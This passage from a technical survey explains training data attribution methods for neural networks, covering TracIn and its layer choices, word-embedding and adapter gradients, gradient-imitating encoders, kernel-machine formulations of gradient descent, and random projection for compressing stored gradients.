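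To measure this for a group of weights W, they divide the total length of the individual updates by the distance the weights moved:

C(W) = Σ_c Σ_i η_c ‖g_W(z_i; θ_c)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖,

where c runs over checkpoints and i over training examples. In a small convolutional network for classifying news articles, the ratio was 16,789 for the bias parameters and 2,555 for the weights. There were only 102 biases among about 21,000 parameters outside the word embeddings. Leaving them out of TracIn made its rankings considerably better at finding examples whose removal changed a prediction.

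Yeh and colleagues then compared the layers of this network. The last two columns below show how much the model's score for the correct class changed after they removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model, averaged over several removal sizes. For a good method, removing proponents lowers the score and removing opponents raises it.

| Layer used | Average gradient cosine between examples | Cancellation ratio | Proponents removed | Opponents removed |
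|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | not reported | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two later layers have higher cancellation ratios and clearly worse results. Their gradients are also more similar across examples, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to "shared logic", meaning that by that depth the network processes many different texts in the same way. The evidence that the first layer beats the full gradient is much weaker, since the two rows are nearly equal.

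Another weakness of the theory is that a parameter can transmit influence even if it doesn't move. Suppose a model has one weight per feature and a shared bias, all starting at zero. Example P has feature 1 and target +1, while example Q has feature 2 and target −1. In full-batch training, their gradients for the bias cancel at every step, so the bias stays at zero. Without Q, the bias would rise to 0.5, and so would the prediction for any input with a new feature. Q therefore affects such predictions through the bias, although Yeh and colleagues use a similar case to argue that the bias is irrelevant. The bias term in TracIn's score has the correct sign for this effect.

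The bias doesn't help distinguish similar examples. In a larger dataset, every example with a target of −1 would change it in much the same way, whatever the example's other features. Shared parameters can therefore carry real influence but be of little use for finding the few examples most relevant to one prediction.

### TracIn on word embeddings

A language model's first layer stores one vector, or embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Yeh and colleagues apply TracIn to this layer alone. Leaving out the sum over checkpoints and the learning rates, the score is

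TracIn-WE(x, x′) = Σ_w g_w(x)·g_w(x′),

where w runs over the words that occur in both texts and g_w is the gradient with respect to the embedding of w. Other words drop out because a text that doesn't contain a word has a zero gradient for its embedding. This makes the score cheap to compute even though the embedding layer of BERT-base, a widely used text model, has 23 million parameters.

This score measures more than word overlap. The embedding layer is a linear layer whose input h is a vector with a 1 for the current word and 0 elsewhere, so h·h′ is 1 if the two words are the same and 0 otherwise. The other factor, d·d′, compares the error signals that reach the words. Because backpropagation carries these signals down through every higher layer, they depend on the word's context and on how much the word matters to the prediction.

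Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with hand-written sentence pairs, where the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first. The gradient similarity for "not" was 0.34 between a pair about not liking an annoying man and a pair about not liking to read. It was −0.12 when the second pair was a contradiction with the opposite label, and −0.05 when "not" occurred only in the phrase "not only".

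In the main experiments, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on 50,000 comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic and on 50,000 news articles in four categories. For each test text, they removed between 10 and 100 top-ranked training texts, retrained ten times for each removal size, and averaged the change in the score for the correct class.

| Method | Toxicity: proponents removed | Toxicity: opponents removed | News: proponents removed | News: opponents removed |
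|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, last layer | −0.008 | 0.014 | −0.018 | 0.033 |
| Representer points | −0.008 | 0.021 | −0.016 | 0.028 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.021 | 0.028 |
| TracIn, word embeddings | −0.100 | 0.149 | −0.166 | 0.130 |
| Word overlap times loss derivatives | −0.067 | 0.063 | −0.090 | 0.072 |

Removing ten texts chosen with word-embedding gradients changed the predictions more than removing 100 chosen with last-layer TracIn. On a sentence-inference dataset with 433,000 pairs, a version of the word-embedding method that keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text scored −0.198 and 0.169, while last-layer TracIn scored 0.006 and 0.026.

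The size of the advantage depends heavily on the model. It was much smaller when the toxicity experiment was repeated with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Word-embedding gradients scored −0.030 and 0.033, while last-layer influence functions scored −0.011 and 0.023.

### When shared words alone produce the score

Word-embedding TracIn reduces to word overlap if the rest of the network treats a word the same way in every context. The simplest such network adds up the word embeddings and takes the dot product with a fixed vector u. Every occurrence of a word then receives the same error signal, e·u, where e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The score for two texts becomes

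e e′ ‖u‖² Σ_w n_w n′_w,

where n_w and n′_w count how often w occurs in each text. Common words appear in nearly every text and do little to separate one from another. A rare name that the test text shares with a single training text can lift that text above others that are much closer in meaning.

The control in the last row of the table above roughly tests this possibility. It multiplies the texts' loss derivatives by their TF-IDF similarity, a standard measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. On toxicity and news, where individual words often indicate the label, the control reached 42% to 67% of the effect of word-embedding gradients. On sentence inference, where a single "not" can reverse the answer, it did no better than last-layer TracIn. The gradients evidently add information about context, but shared words and labels are enough to produce a large part of the effect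 on the first two tasks.

Single words can also dominate a score in a full BERT-type model. In one example, a training comment labelled non-toxic contained both "lazy" and "end it". Its score with one toxic test comment was −9.2, of which "lazy" contributed −7.6. Its score with another was −3.45, of which "end" contributed −3.12. With this breakdown by word, a person can see at once why the method paired two texts.

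A large contribution from a shared word can be accurate, because training on a text changes the embeddings of its words. Yeh and colleagues also restricted the search to the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment. Removing examples from this group didn't change the predictions, whichever method chose the examples. They saw effects only after freezing the word embeddings during fine-tuning, so that only the other layers could learn. Word-embedding gradients then scored −0.018 and 0.026, still better than the last-layer methods.

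Because the texts shared few words, those scores came mainly from the start and end markers, which every input contains, and from other frequent words. Without them, the effect disappeared. The markers' gradients evidently reflect the meaning of the whole text, but they weren't enough alone. In the main toxicity experiment, a version that used only the two markers scored 0.016 for proponents, which is the wrong sign.

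### Disagreement in larger models

Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to models trained end to end to output one classification score, and say it may not hold for models that generate text. Later work has found different layers to be best.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, challenge the 2022 result. They added noise to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30% of training examples with the worst scores and retrained with ten random seeds. Middle attention layers gave the best scores for this kind of filtering, and the cancellation ratio did not reliably predict which layers would work. However, they tested a simplified version of the ratio, computed from a single checkpoint to save time. Their task also differed from that of the 2022 experiments, which was to find the training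 examples behind one particular prediction. Filtering requires a general judgment about which examples do harm.

Vitel and Chhabra also found that results depend on how one combines the layers. Adding raw scores lets a layer with large values outweigh the rest. They instead ranked the training examples for each layer and each validation example, then added the ranks, which often gave better results than averaging the scores.

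Two papers from 2026 also favour different parts of the network. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* tried gradients from various layers to select fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and found that a stable region in the middle worked best. It suggests that early layers mostly reflect wording and late layers the format of the output. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* instead uses the final layer, which turns activations into scores for the next word. On ordinary web text, this layer held most of the gradient's energy, and each internal layer contributed only a few percent. One can compute the final layer's gradient from the last activations and the prediction errors, without backpropagation through the network.

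However, gradient energy measures size, and the previous section showed that size is a poor guide to relevance. But because the energy is concentrated in the final layer, the dot product of two full gradients in such a model may mostly reflect that layer, even though it is computed over every parameter.

### Selecting components

One can search for the parts of the network that work best instead of choosing a layer in advance. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this in *Select or Project?* for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They divided the model into 113 components, consisting of seven weight matrices in each of 16 layers plus the word embeddings.

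The test started from 988 prompt-response pairs in the model's fine-tuning data. In the paraphrased setting, another language model rewrote both the prompt and the response. In the model-generated setting, the fine-tuned model wrote its own response to the paraphrased prompt. The test counted a success when the gradient of the new text had a higher cosine similarity with the gradient of the original example than with the gradient of any of four other training examples that shared many words with it. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

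| Gradient used | Paraphrased | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| MLP gate matrices (average over layers) | 0.992 | 0.256 |
| Attention value matrices (average over layers) | 0.980 | 0.198 |
| Word embeddings | 0.993 | 0.231 |
| Greedily selected components | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

Comparing part of the gradient can work better than comparing all of it because the full cosine is a weighted average of the components' cosines, with more weight on components where the gradients are long. Suppose a component of length 1 has a cosine of 0.9 with the original and 0.1 with a distractor, while a component of length 3 has cosines of 0.5 and 0.6. The weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the full cosine is 0.54 for the original and 0.55 for the distractor. The distractor ranks higher, even though the short component alone would rank the original well ahead.

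The greedy search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves retrieval. The dot product of two full gradients is the sum of their components' dot products, so Hinterleitner and colleagues could compute the component products once and then test any combination by adding the stored values. The computation took about four hours. Random projection, which shortens the whole gradient, took more than 900 hours across all the sizes they tested, and would have taken an estimated 300 with the gradients cached. It reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly, so it also retrieved model-generated text poorly.

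The figures for the selected components are probably too high, because the search chose them to maximize the same accuracy that the table reports. With 988 queries, the best of 113 useless components would reach about 0.23 by luck, and each further step of the search could raise the accuracy by luck again. Using a separate set of queries for the final measurement would have avoided this bias. The averages for whole types of component don't have this problem, and the MLP gate matrices still beat both chance and the full gradient.

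The model-generated setting also has no clear right answer. The model may have drawn its response from many training examples, or from pretraining, so failing to retrieve the original isn't necessarily an error. In the paraphrased setting the right answer is clear, but a good measure of textual meaning could probably find it too.

Early and late layers did best on model-generated text and middle layers did worst, the reverse of the pattern in the data-selection studies above. This may be because recognizing one specific text requires a gradient that preserves the details distinguishing it from its neighbours, while data selection benefits from features that many useful examples share. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* offers some support for this explanation, reporting that cosines between pairs of examples varied least in the middle layers and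 more again near the output. If this explanation is right, no single layer is best for attribution in general.

### Gradients of adapters

Many developers now fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition UV, so that the layer computes (W + UV)h. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million entries. If U and V each have rank 8, they have 65,536 entries in total, so the gradient is 256 times shorter than the gradient for W.

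Adapter gradients keep the structure of the full gradient. For a single word with layer input h and error signal d, the gradient is d(Vh)ᵀ for U and (Uᵀd)hᵀ for V. The dot product for two examples is therefore

(d·d′)(Vh·Vh′) + (Uᵀd·Uᵀd′)(h·h′).

For LoRA parameters, the gradient-similarity score is the sum of two terms, each of which multiplies a comparison of error signals by a comparison of activations. The first term passes the activations through a small matrix V before comparing them, and the second does the same to the error signals with a small matrix U. LoRA normally starts with U at zero and V random, so the second term is initially zero, and the score is the comparison of full error signals multiplied by the comparison of randomly compressed activations.

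If developers fine-tuned the model with adapters, only the adapter parameters changed, so TracIn on the adapters covers all of fine-tuning but not pretraining. Someone can also attach adapters to a model trained without them, but the gradients then describe a fine-tuning run that never happened. In both cases, computing the gradients still requires a forward and backward pass through the large model for every training example, which takes most of the compute on a large dataset.

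### Encoders that imitate gradient rankings

Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, avoid most of those passes by training a small text encoder to predict the results. They first compute adapter gradients for a sample of training and query texts, using only the responses and leaving out the word embeddings and the final layer, which they found noisy. They then train the encoder so that the cosines between its text embeddings match those between the gradients. Scoring a new text then takes one pass through the encoder.

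With a target model of 4 billion parameters, Influcoder was 35 times faster than the best gradient method in the comparison, and 18 times faster when that method used a smaller model as a stand-in. Counting encoder training, Influcoder became more efficient overall than the stand-in method after about 25,000 texts.

Kachler and colleagues tested it on two retrieval tasks with a different, 1-billion-parameter model. One task was to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000, in two versions of the pool, and the other was to find the training texts that express a given fact. In the table, average precision measures how near the top the toxic examples rank. Recall is the share of the relevant texts that appear in the top 50, and reciprocal rank is 1 if the first result is always relevant.

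| Method | Toxicity, average precision (two pools) | Facts, recall | Facts, reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 0.292, 0.295 | 0.349 | 0.583 |
| Encoder before imitation training | 0.544, 0.554 | 0.279 | 0.753 |
| Target model's hidden states | 0.404, 0.422 | 0.376 | 0.791 |
| Adapter gradients (LESS) | 0.659, 0.758 | 0.499 | 0.767 |
| Influcoder | 0.646, 0.714 | 0.460 | 0.830 |

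Imitation training clearly improved the encoder, which came close to the adapter gradients on most measures. However, some of the improvement on toxicity may have come from learning to recognize toxic text rather than from learning about the model's gradients, because Kachler and colleagues trained the encoder for this task on other collections of toxic and harmless conversations. Training the same encoder as an ordinary toxicity classifier would distinguish between the two explanations.

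The Influcoder paper averages each training text's scores over all the queries before measuring how well the encoder reproduces gradient rankings. An encoder can do well on this measure by learning which texts score highly in general, even if it matches individual queries poorly. The music experiments in the previous section revealed this kind of global influence. The paper also reports that accuracy drops significantly on kinds of text the encoder hasn't seen.

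Influcoder learns to reproduce gradient cosines from a single checkpoint, so it can't correct their errors. AirRep, an earlier encoder introduced in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), avoids this limit by learning from the measured effects of data in thousands of small training runs. Those runs require much more initial computation than the few hundred gradients Influcoder needs.

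### When representation similarity is enough

Comparing hidden states or text embeddings takes far less compute than comparing gradients, and for some purposes it works about as well. In the table above, hidden states ranked a relevant fact first slightly more often than LESS did, but found fewer of the relevant texts overall. They are a reasonable choice for finding related texts for a person to check, or for narrowing millions of candidates to a few thousand before computing gradients. In a classifier, searching within a single class also adds the missing label information.

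The results don't transfer well between uses, though. Hidden states were much worse than adapter gradients at finding toxic examples, and also worse than a general-purpose text encoder. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, hidden states, text embeddings and word overlap, using seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately in their rankings. Agreement between different kinds was low and varied with the task, but changed little from one model to another.

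Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different kinds of method can perform similarly in practice because they agree on which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings differ. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They take the difference between one method's scores for two random training examples and use it to predict which example the other method ranks higher. With that difference as the only input, accuracy depends almost entirely on Kendall's rank correlation between the full rankings. For example, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to agreement on 65% of pairs. The methods more likely perform similarly because many practical tests depend only on a few obvious examples at the top of the rankings.

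Similar representations can't establish that training on a text changed the model's behaviour, because the model may already have fitted that text perfectly. Representation similarity also can't identify opponents, which are training examples that push a prediction the wrong way. In a classifier, a mislabelled copy of the test input is an opponent, yet it gets the highest possible score. A language model's hidden states reflect the response as well as the prompt, since both are part of the text, but they don't measure how far or in which direction a training step on that response would move the parameters.

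In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) accept these limits for Steerling-8B, a language model designed to trace its outputs to input words, concepts and training data. To find training data for an output, they translate Steerling-8B's internal representation of that output into the embedding space of a separate model, which they had used to index the training corpus, and retrieve the nearest passages. They describe this as a scalable proxy for influence, not a causal account. The search could return a passage that was added to the index after training and so had no part in producing the output.

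## Gradient-trained networks as kernel machines

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input x with every training input x_i, and its output is Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b. The kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs, and training sets the coefficients a_i and the constant b, which are the same for every x. Domingos (2020) argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that gradient descent always produces a model of roughly this form, with a kernel made of gradient products. The derivation also gives TracIn a firmer basis, because it shows that summing gradient products is exact when the learning rate is infinitesimally small.

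Domingos's result expresses a prediction as a sum over training examples, covers every parameter, and holds wherever training stops. The last-layer representer theorem gives a similar sum, but it covers only the last layer and requires a stationary point.

### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

Let f_t(x) be the model's output on x at time t, assumed to be a single number. Let ℓ′_i(t) be the derivative of the loss on training example i with respect to the output f_t(x_i). For the squared loss of the two-example problem, this is the prediction error. As the learning rate shrinks towards zero, gradient descent approaches a continuous path called gradient flow:

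dθ/dt = −Σ_i ℓ′_i(t) ∇f_t(x_i).

By the chain rule, the output on x changes at the rate ∇f_t(x)·dθ/dt, so

df_t(x)/dt = −Σ_i ℓ′_i(t) K_t(x, x_i), where K_t(x, x_i) = ∇f_t(x)·∇f_t(x_i).

K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. Integrating from the start of training to time T gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt.

The final output is therefore the initial output plus one term per training example. Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of the tangent kernel alone, ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x_i) dt.

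To recover TracIn, multiply both sides of the rate equation by the loss derivative of the test example. The left side becomes the rate of change of the test loss, and each tangent kernel on the right becomes a dot product of loss gradients. Integrating gives

L(z′; θ_0) − L(z′; θ_T) = Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ g_t(z_i)·g_t(z′) dt.

Replacing the integral with a sum over steps of length η gives TracIn for full-batch training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, call the integral on the right the loss path kernel. The equation is the continuous counterpart of the completeness lemma, but it also specifies how to divide credit when several examples train the model at once.

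### One joint step on two examples

In the regression problem from the first section, suppose the first step uses the sum of A's and B's gradients with a learning rate of 0.1. The weights move from (0, 0) to (−0.5, 0), and the test prediction moves from 0 to −0.5. A contributes −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 and B contributes −0.1 × 3 = −0.3, which add up exactly to the change in the prediction even though the step is not infinitesimal.

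Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) explain in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that, for finite steps, Domingos's sum generally has an error that grows with the sum of the squared learning rates. In linear regression, however, the error is zero because the tangent kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, which doesn't depend on the weights.

The loss is curved even when the model is linear, so first-order scores only approximate its change. The test loss falls by 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125, but the first-order scores of 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.5. The scores are calculated as if the test error stayed at 1 throughout the step, but it shrinks to 0.5.

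Attributing the loss instead of the output can also change the sign of an example's share. If gradient flow continues until the model fits both examples, the test prediction reaches −1, with −1.12 from A and +0.12 from B. Representer points gave the same shares as the penalty shrank to zero. The two inputs point in different directions, so only one combination of them gives the final weights.

B pushes the test prediction down at first. A's pull soon carries the prediction for B past its target, and B then pushes the test prediction up for the rest of training, by a larger total amount. The loss attribution weights each push by the test error at the time. B's early push came when that error was large, so B contributes 0.035 to the total loss reduction, and A contributes 0.465. B is therefore a weak proponent of the test example, although its net contribution to the output opposes the final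 prediction.

### Is the result really a kernel machine?

To make his sum look like a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel. The coefficient of example i becomes

a_i(x) = −∫ ℓ′_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt / ∫ K_t(x, x_i) dt,

an average of the negative loss derivative, weighted by the tangent kernel. It depends on x, whereas the coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine do not. The constant b also depends on x, because it is the initial network's output.

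Domingos acknowledges both differences, but they weaken the claim considerably. If the coefficients can vary freely with x, almost any function has this form. One could set all but one coefficient to zero and choose the remaining one to give the desired output, provided its kernel value isn't zero. Domingos's coefficients aren't arbitrary, but calling them averages can be misleading because the tangent kernel can be negative. For example, if K_t is 1 and the loss derivative is −1 for one unit of time, and then K_t is −0.9 and the derivative is −0.1 for another unit, the "average" derivative is −9.1, far outside the range of the values averaged.

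Courtois and colleagues find these coefficients hard to interpret and prefer to leave the loss derivative inside the integral. They point out that, under gradient flow, the output's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. This is enough for attribution, which needs one term per example but doesn't need that term to split into a coefficient and a kernel.

The theorem is also too general to support the conclusions Domingos draws about deep learning. He argues that deep networks essentially memorize their training data and compare new inputs with it, and that this casts doubt on the common view that they discover new representations. But the proof uses only the chain rule and the fact that the loss is a sum over examples, so it applies equally to a network that has learned a useful rule and to one trained on random labels. The theorem doesn't rule out learned representations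 either, since training changes the parameters on which the tangent kernel depends. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, note that the best trained networks consistently outperform kernel methods that use the tangent kernel of an untrained network, which suggests that these changes to the kernel matter.

Courtois and colleagues tested a related claim, that networks should do poorly far from their training data because kernel machines do. They trained an image network to fill in shapes from their outlines. It was almost perfect on shapes like those in training but failed on more complicated ones, and they interpreted this result as support for Domingos.

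However, they also studied a one-dimensional version in which the network receives a row of 128 zeros and ones and must output at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. A network with a suitable structure, trained on rows with ten ones, had an error of only 10⁻⁷ on rows with twenty. Enlarging one of its filters stopped it from converging. A sum over training examples describes all these networks, so the existence of such a sum can't explain why only some learned the general rule.

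### An exact sum for finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, and Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, show how to make the sum exact for them. A gradient step moves the parameters along a straight line from θ_s to θ_{s+1}. The training gradients at θ_s determine this line, and they stay fixed during the step. The test gradient, however, changes along the line. Averaging it over the whole line gives the exact change in output:

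f_{s+1}(x) − f_s(x) = −η Σ_i ℓ′_i(s) [∫₀¹ ∇f(x; θ_s + u(θ_{s+1} − θ_s)) du]·∇f(x_i; θ_s).

TracIn's first-order approximation evaluates the test gradient only at the start of the line. For the loss in the joint step, the exact version uses the average test error of 0.75 instead of the initial error of 1. A's share becomes 0.15 and B's becomes 0.225, which add up to the true drop of 0.375.

Bell and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, saving the parameters after every step. Sums that used the test gradient at 200 points per step matched the network's predictions well, but sums that used only one point per step didn't. On a simpler three-class problem, 100 points reproduced the outputs to within rounding error.

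The individual shares can add up exactly to the total without being unique. Bell and colleagues observe that one can also go from θ_s to θ_{s+1} by changing one parameter at a time, and that the total is the same. But the individual shares can differ, as the loss reduction in the joint step shows.

| How the sum treats the step | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test gradient at the start only | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
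| Average over the straight line | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| First weight, then second weight | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |

The straight line treats all parameters alike and is the natural choice. Using the average of the two gradients for the step instead gives shares of 0.088 and 0.131, the same as the Shapley values calculated earlier for that batch.

Instead of averaging, one can add a correction for curvature. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) derives such corrections for the outputs of models trained with gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and momentum. For the test loss in the joint step, the same kind of correction is a second-order term of 0.125, and subtracting it from 0.5 gives the correct total of 0.375.

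### Moving the loss into the kernel

Even with an exact sum, Bell and colleagues generally obtain a separate kernel machine for each training step, because the loss derivatives change from step to step. Combining these machines into one requires the derivatives to stay constant. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, they keep the derivatives constant by treating the logarithm of the predicted probability as the network's output. The loss is then the negative of the output for the labelled class, so its derivative is always −1 with respect to that output and 0 with respect to the others.

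Under this definition, the prediction error becomes part of the gradient of the log-probability, which shrinks as the model fits the example, so the kernel takes over the role of the changing coefficients. The construction is also asymmetric, because it averages test gradients over each step but takes training gradients only at its start. A kernel must be symmetric, so Bell and colleagues label each input as a training or test point and use the label to decide where to evaluate its gradient. This satisfies the formal definition of a kernel, but the similarity of two images depends on which of them is labelled as training data.

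*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) instead assumes that the loss derivative of each training example keeps the same sign throughout training, so the sign can serve as the coefficient and the size can go into the kernel. Bell and colleagues object that the size depends on only one of the two inputs, so the resulting kernel isn't symmetric. The assumption is also restrictive, since it fails even in the two-example problem, where B's error changes sign.

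The loss path kernel avoids the asymmetry by comparing loss gradients on both sides. Chen and colleagues prove that it is a valid kernel and that every training example has the same coefficient, which is −1/n when training minimizes the average loss. The remaining term is the test example's initial loss, which still varies with the example, so they call the result a "general kernel machine". The kernel compares labelled examples rather than inputs, so computing it requires the test example's label. It can therefore be used to explain a loss, but not to directly predict the label of a new image.

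Chen and colleagues use the kernel to bound how much a network's loss on new data can exceed its training loss. In one comparison, their bound was 55 times tighter than an existing bound based on the tangent kernel. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) tightens the bound further and removes its dependence on training sets other than the one used. The kernel still depends on that training set, which is a limitation for attribution because removing one example can change the similarity between all the others.

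### Very wide networks

For very wide networks, the difficulties with coefficients and changing kernels largely disappear. With suitable initialization and learning rates, the parameters of such a network hardly move during training, so the tangent kernel stays almost constant. In the limit of infinite width, it doesn't change at all. Training to convergence with squared loss then gives the same predictions as kernel regression:

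f(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i), with α = K⁻¹(y − f_0),

where K in the second formula is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, y contains the targets, and f_0 contains the initial outputs on the training inputs. The coefficients no longer depend on x.

A linear model has a constant tangent kernel at any width, so this formula applies to the two-example problem. The kernel matrix has rows (2, 3) and (3, 17), which gives coefficients of −0.56 for A and 0.04 for B. Multiplying these by the kernel values 2 and 3 gives the same shares as before, −1.12 and +0.12.

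A fixed kernel also lets us calculate what the model would predict without a given training example. If we delete B's row and column from the kernel matrix and solve again, A's coefficient is −0.5 and the test prediction is −1, the same as before. The gradient products alone aren't enough for this calculation, because it requires inverting the matrix that describes how the training examples overlap, much as the influence function requires an inverse Hessian.

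Ordinary networks aren't wide enough for the formula to be exact. Guo and colleagues emphasize that the tangent kernels of these networks change substantially during training and come to reflect the data. In such networks, removing a training example can change both the coefficients and the kernel.

### Extending the account to modern optimizers

Domingos's proof covers full-batch gradient descent. He sketched an extension to random batches but left other optimizers as an open question. Guo and colleagues derive versions for stochastic gradient descent, momentum (which, like Adam, carries past gradients forward), RMSprop and Adam. Their results describe the expected output over random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate, so they are more useful for understanding how an optimizer typically behaves than for tracing one particular model.

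*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact account of a single AdamW training run. Each example's contribution to a step follows AdamW's update, including the gradients carried over from earlier batches and the rescaling of each parameter. Like Bell and colleagues' method, it averages the test gradient over each step. A separate term covers weight decay, which belongs to no training example. In a small Transformer trained on addition modulo 113, this term outweighed the contributions from the data in the last phase of training.

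For the same Transformer, the sum matched only 74.8% of the network's predictions when averaging over 10 points per step, but matched all of them with 100 points. For two image classifiers, 10 points were enough for over 99% agreement.

Storing every contribution separately would take memory proportional to the product of the numbers of steps, parameters, training examples and outputs. Eichin and colleagues therefore used 37 saved checkpoints of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and simulated one training step at each with a newly sampled batch. The loss changed by −6.05 × 10⁻⁴ on average, and the summed contributions reproduced the change with an average error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸. This confirms that the calculation works at that scale, but it covers only the simulated steps, not the trillions of tokens in the original training run.

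### An account of one run

An exact account describes one training run and, like representer values, doesn't predict what would happen if an example were left out. The shares below divide the test prediction in the two-example problem between the examples, and each example's effect compares training on both with training on only the other.

| Training | Share of A | Effect of A | Share of B | Effect of B |
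|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint step | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Gradient flow to convergence | −1.12 | −0.82 | +0.12 | 0 |

After one step, the shares match the effects because both examples' gradients are computed at the same starting weights, so neither example has influenced the other's gradient. By convergence, each example has changed the other's gradients, and the shares no longer match the effects.

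Making the account more exact doesn't solve this problem. In counterfactual tests on small image classifiers, Eichin and colleagues' data scores did about as well as TracIn's and slightly worse than TRAK's. They say the method isn't designed to give causal explanations.

Such an account is better used to choose what to test, as Eichin and colleagues' study of the Transformer shows. The contributions of different layers suggested that the middle layers had learned a general method for modular addition before the outer layers could use it. The researchers then copied the trained attention layer and the first linear layer after it into a new, randomly initialized network. The new network generalized within 200 steps, whereas the original needed more than 1,900 to reach full test accuracy.

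## Compressing and storing gradients for large training sets

Scoring a training set against a new prediction requires the gradient of every training example. Recomputing these gradients for each prediction would be very slow, so most large-scale methods compute them once and store them. But one gradient of a billion-parameter model takes up 4 GB at 4 bytes per number, and a million of them take up 4 petabytes. At 3 GB per second, roughly the loading speed in one of the experiments below, reading them would take about 15 days. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each reduces the total to about 8 GB, which takes less than three seconds to read.

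Compression makes later queries faster, but it doesn't remove the initial cost of computing every training gradient once.

### Random projection

Pruthi and colleagues already proposed storing short "sketches" of the training gradients in 2020. A random projection multiplies a gradient g with p entries by a random matrix R that has p columns but only k rows. The entries of R are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/k. Every gradient goes through the same matrix, and the dot product of two compressed gradients then estimates the original one:

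(Rg)·(Rg′) ≈ g·g′.

To see why this works, take a single row r of the matrix, which turns the two gradients into the numbers r·g and r·g′. Their product is the sum of r_i r_j g_i g′_j over all pairs of parameters i and j. If i and j differ, r_i and r_j are independent with mean zero, so the term averages zero. If i = j, the term averages g_i g′_i / k. Adding these averages over all parameters and all k rows gives g·g′.

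In the regression problem from the first section, suppose we compress each gradient at w = 0 to one number by giving its two entries random signs and adding them. If the signs are equal, A and the test example both become 2 and B becomes 3, so the scores are 4 for A and 6 for B. If the signs are opposite, the test example becomes 0 and so do both scores. The scores average to 2 for A and 3 for B, which are exactly the Grad-Dot scores, but neither case alone gives scores close to these. Using more rows of random signs reduces this error by averaging.

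For two unrelated gradients, the error in the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√k. It is smaller for similar gradients, about (1 − c²)/√k if their true cosine is c. Neither formula depends on the number of parameters, which is why a few thousand numbers can replace a billion. However, halving the error takes four times as much storage.

The noise is more likely to affect which examples rank highest when the true cosines are small and there are many other examples. The last two columns of this table show how many of a million unrelated training examples, each with a true cosine of zero, would score above 0.1 and above 0.03 through noise alone.

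| Numbers per gradient | Storage for a million | Error in the cosine | Unrelated examples above 0.1 | Unrelated examples above 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.26 GB | 0.088 | 129,000 | 367,000 |
| 1,024 | 2 GB | 0.031 | 690 | 169,000 |
| 4,096 | 8 GB | 0.016 | 0 | 27,000 |
| 65,536 | 131 GB | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

When gradients are compressed to 128 dimensions, a relevant example with a cosine of 0.1 can't be distinguished from unrelated ones. With 4,096 dimensions it can, but an example with a cosine of 0.03 still can't. Nautiyal decided against 128 dimensions because an error of about 0.09 would have been comparable to the signal from the planted word.

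### CountSketch

Compressing a gradient with an ordinary random projection can take more computation than computing the gradient did. If a gradient with a billion parameters is projected to 4,096 numbers, the projection matrix has about 4 trillion entries, and each gradient requires one multiplication per entry. Computing the gradient of a 500-token text takes only about 1.5 trillion multiplications.

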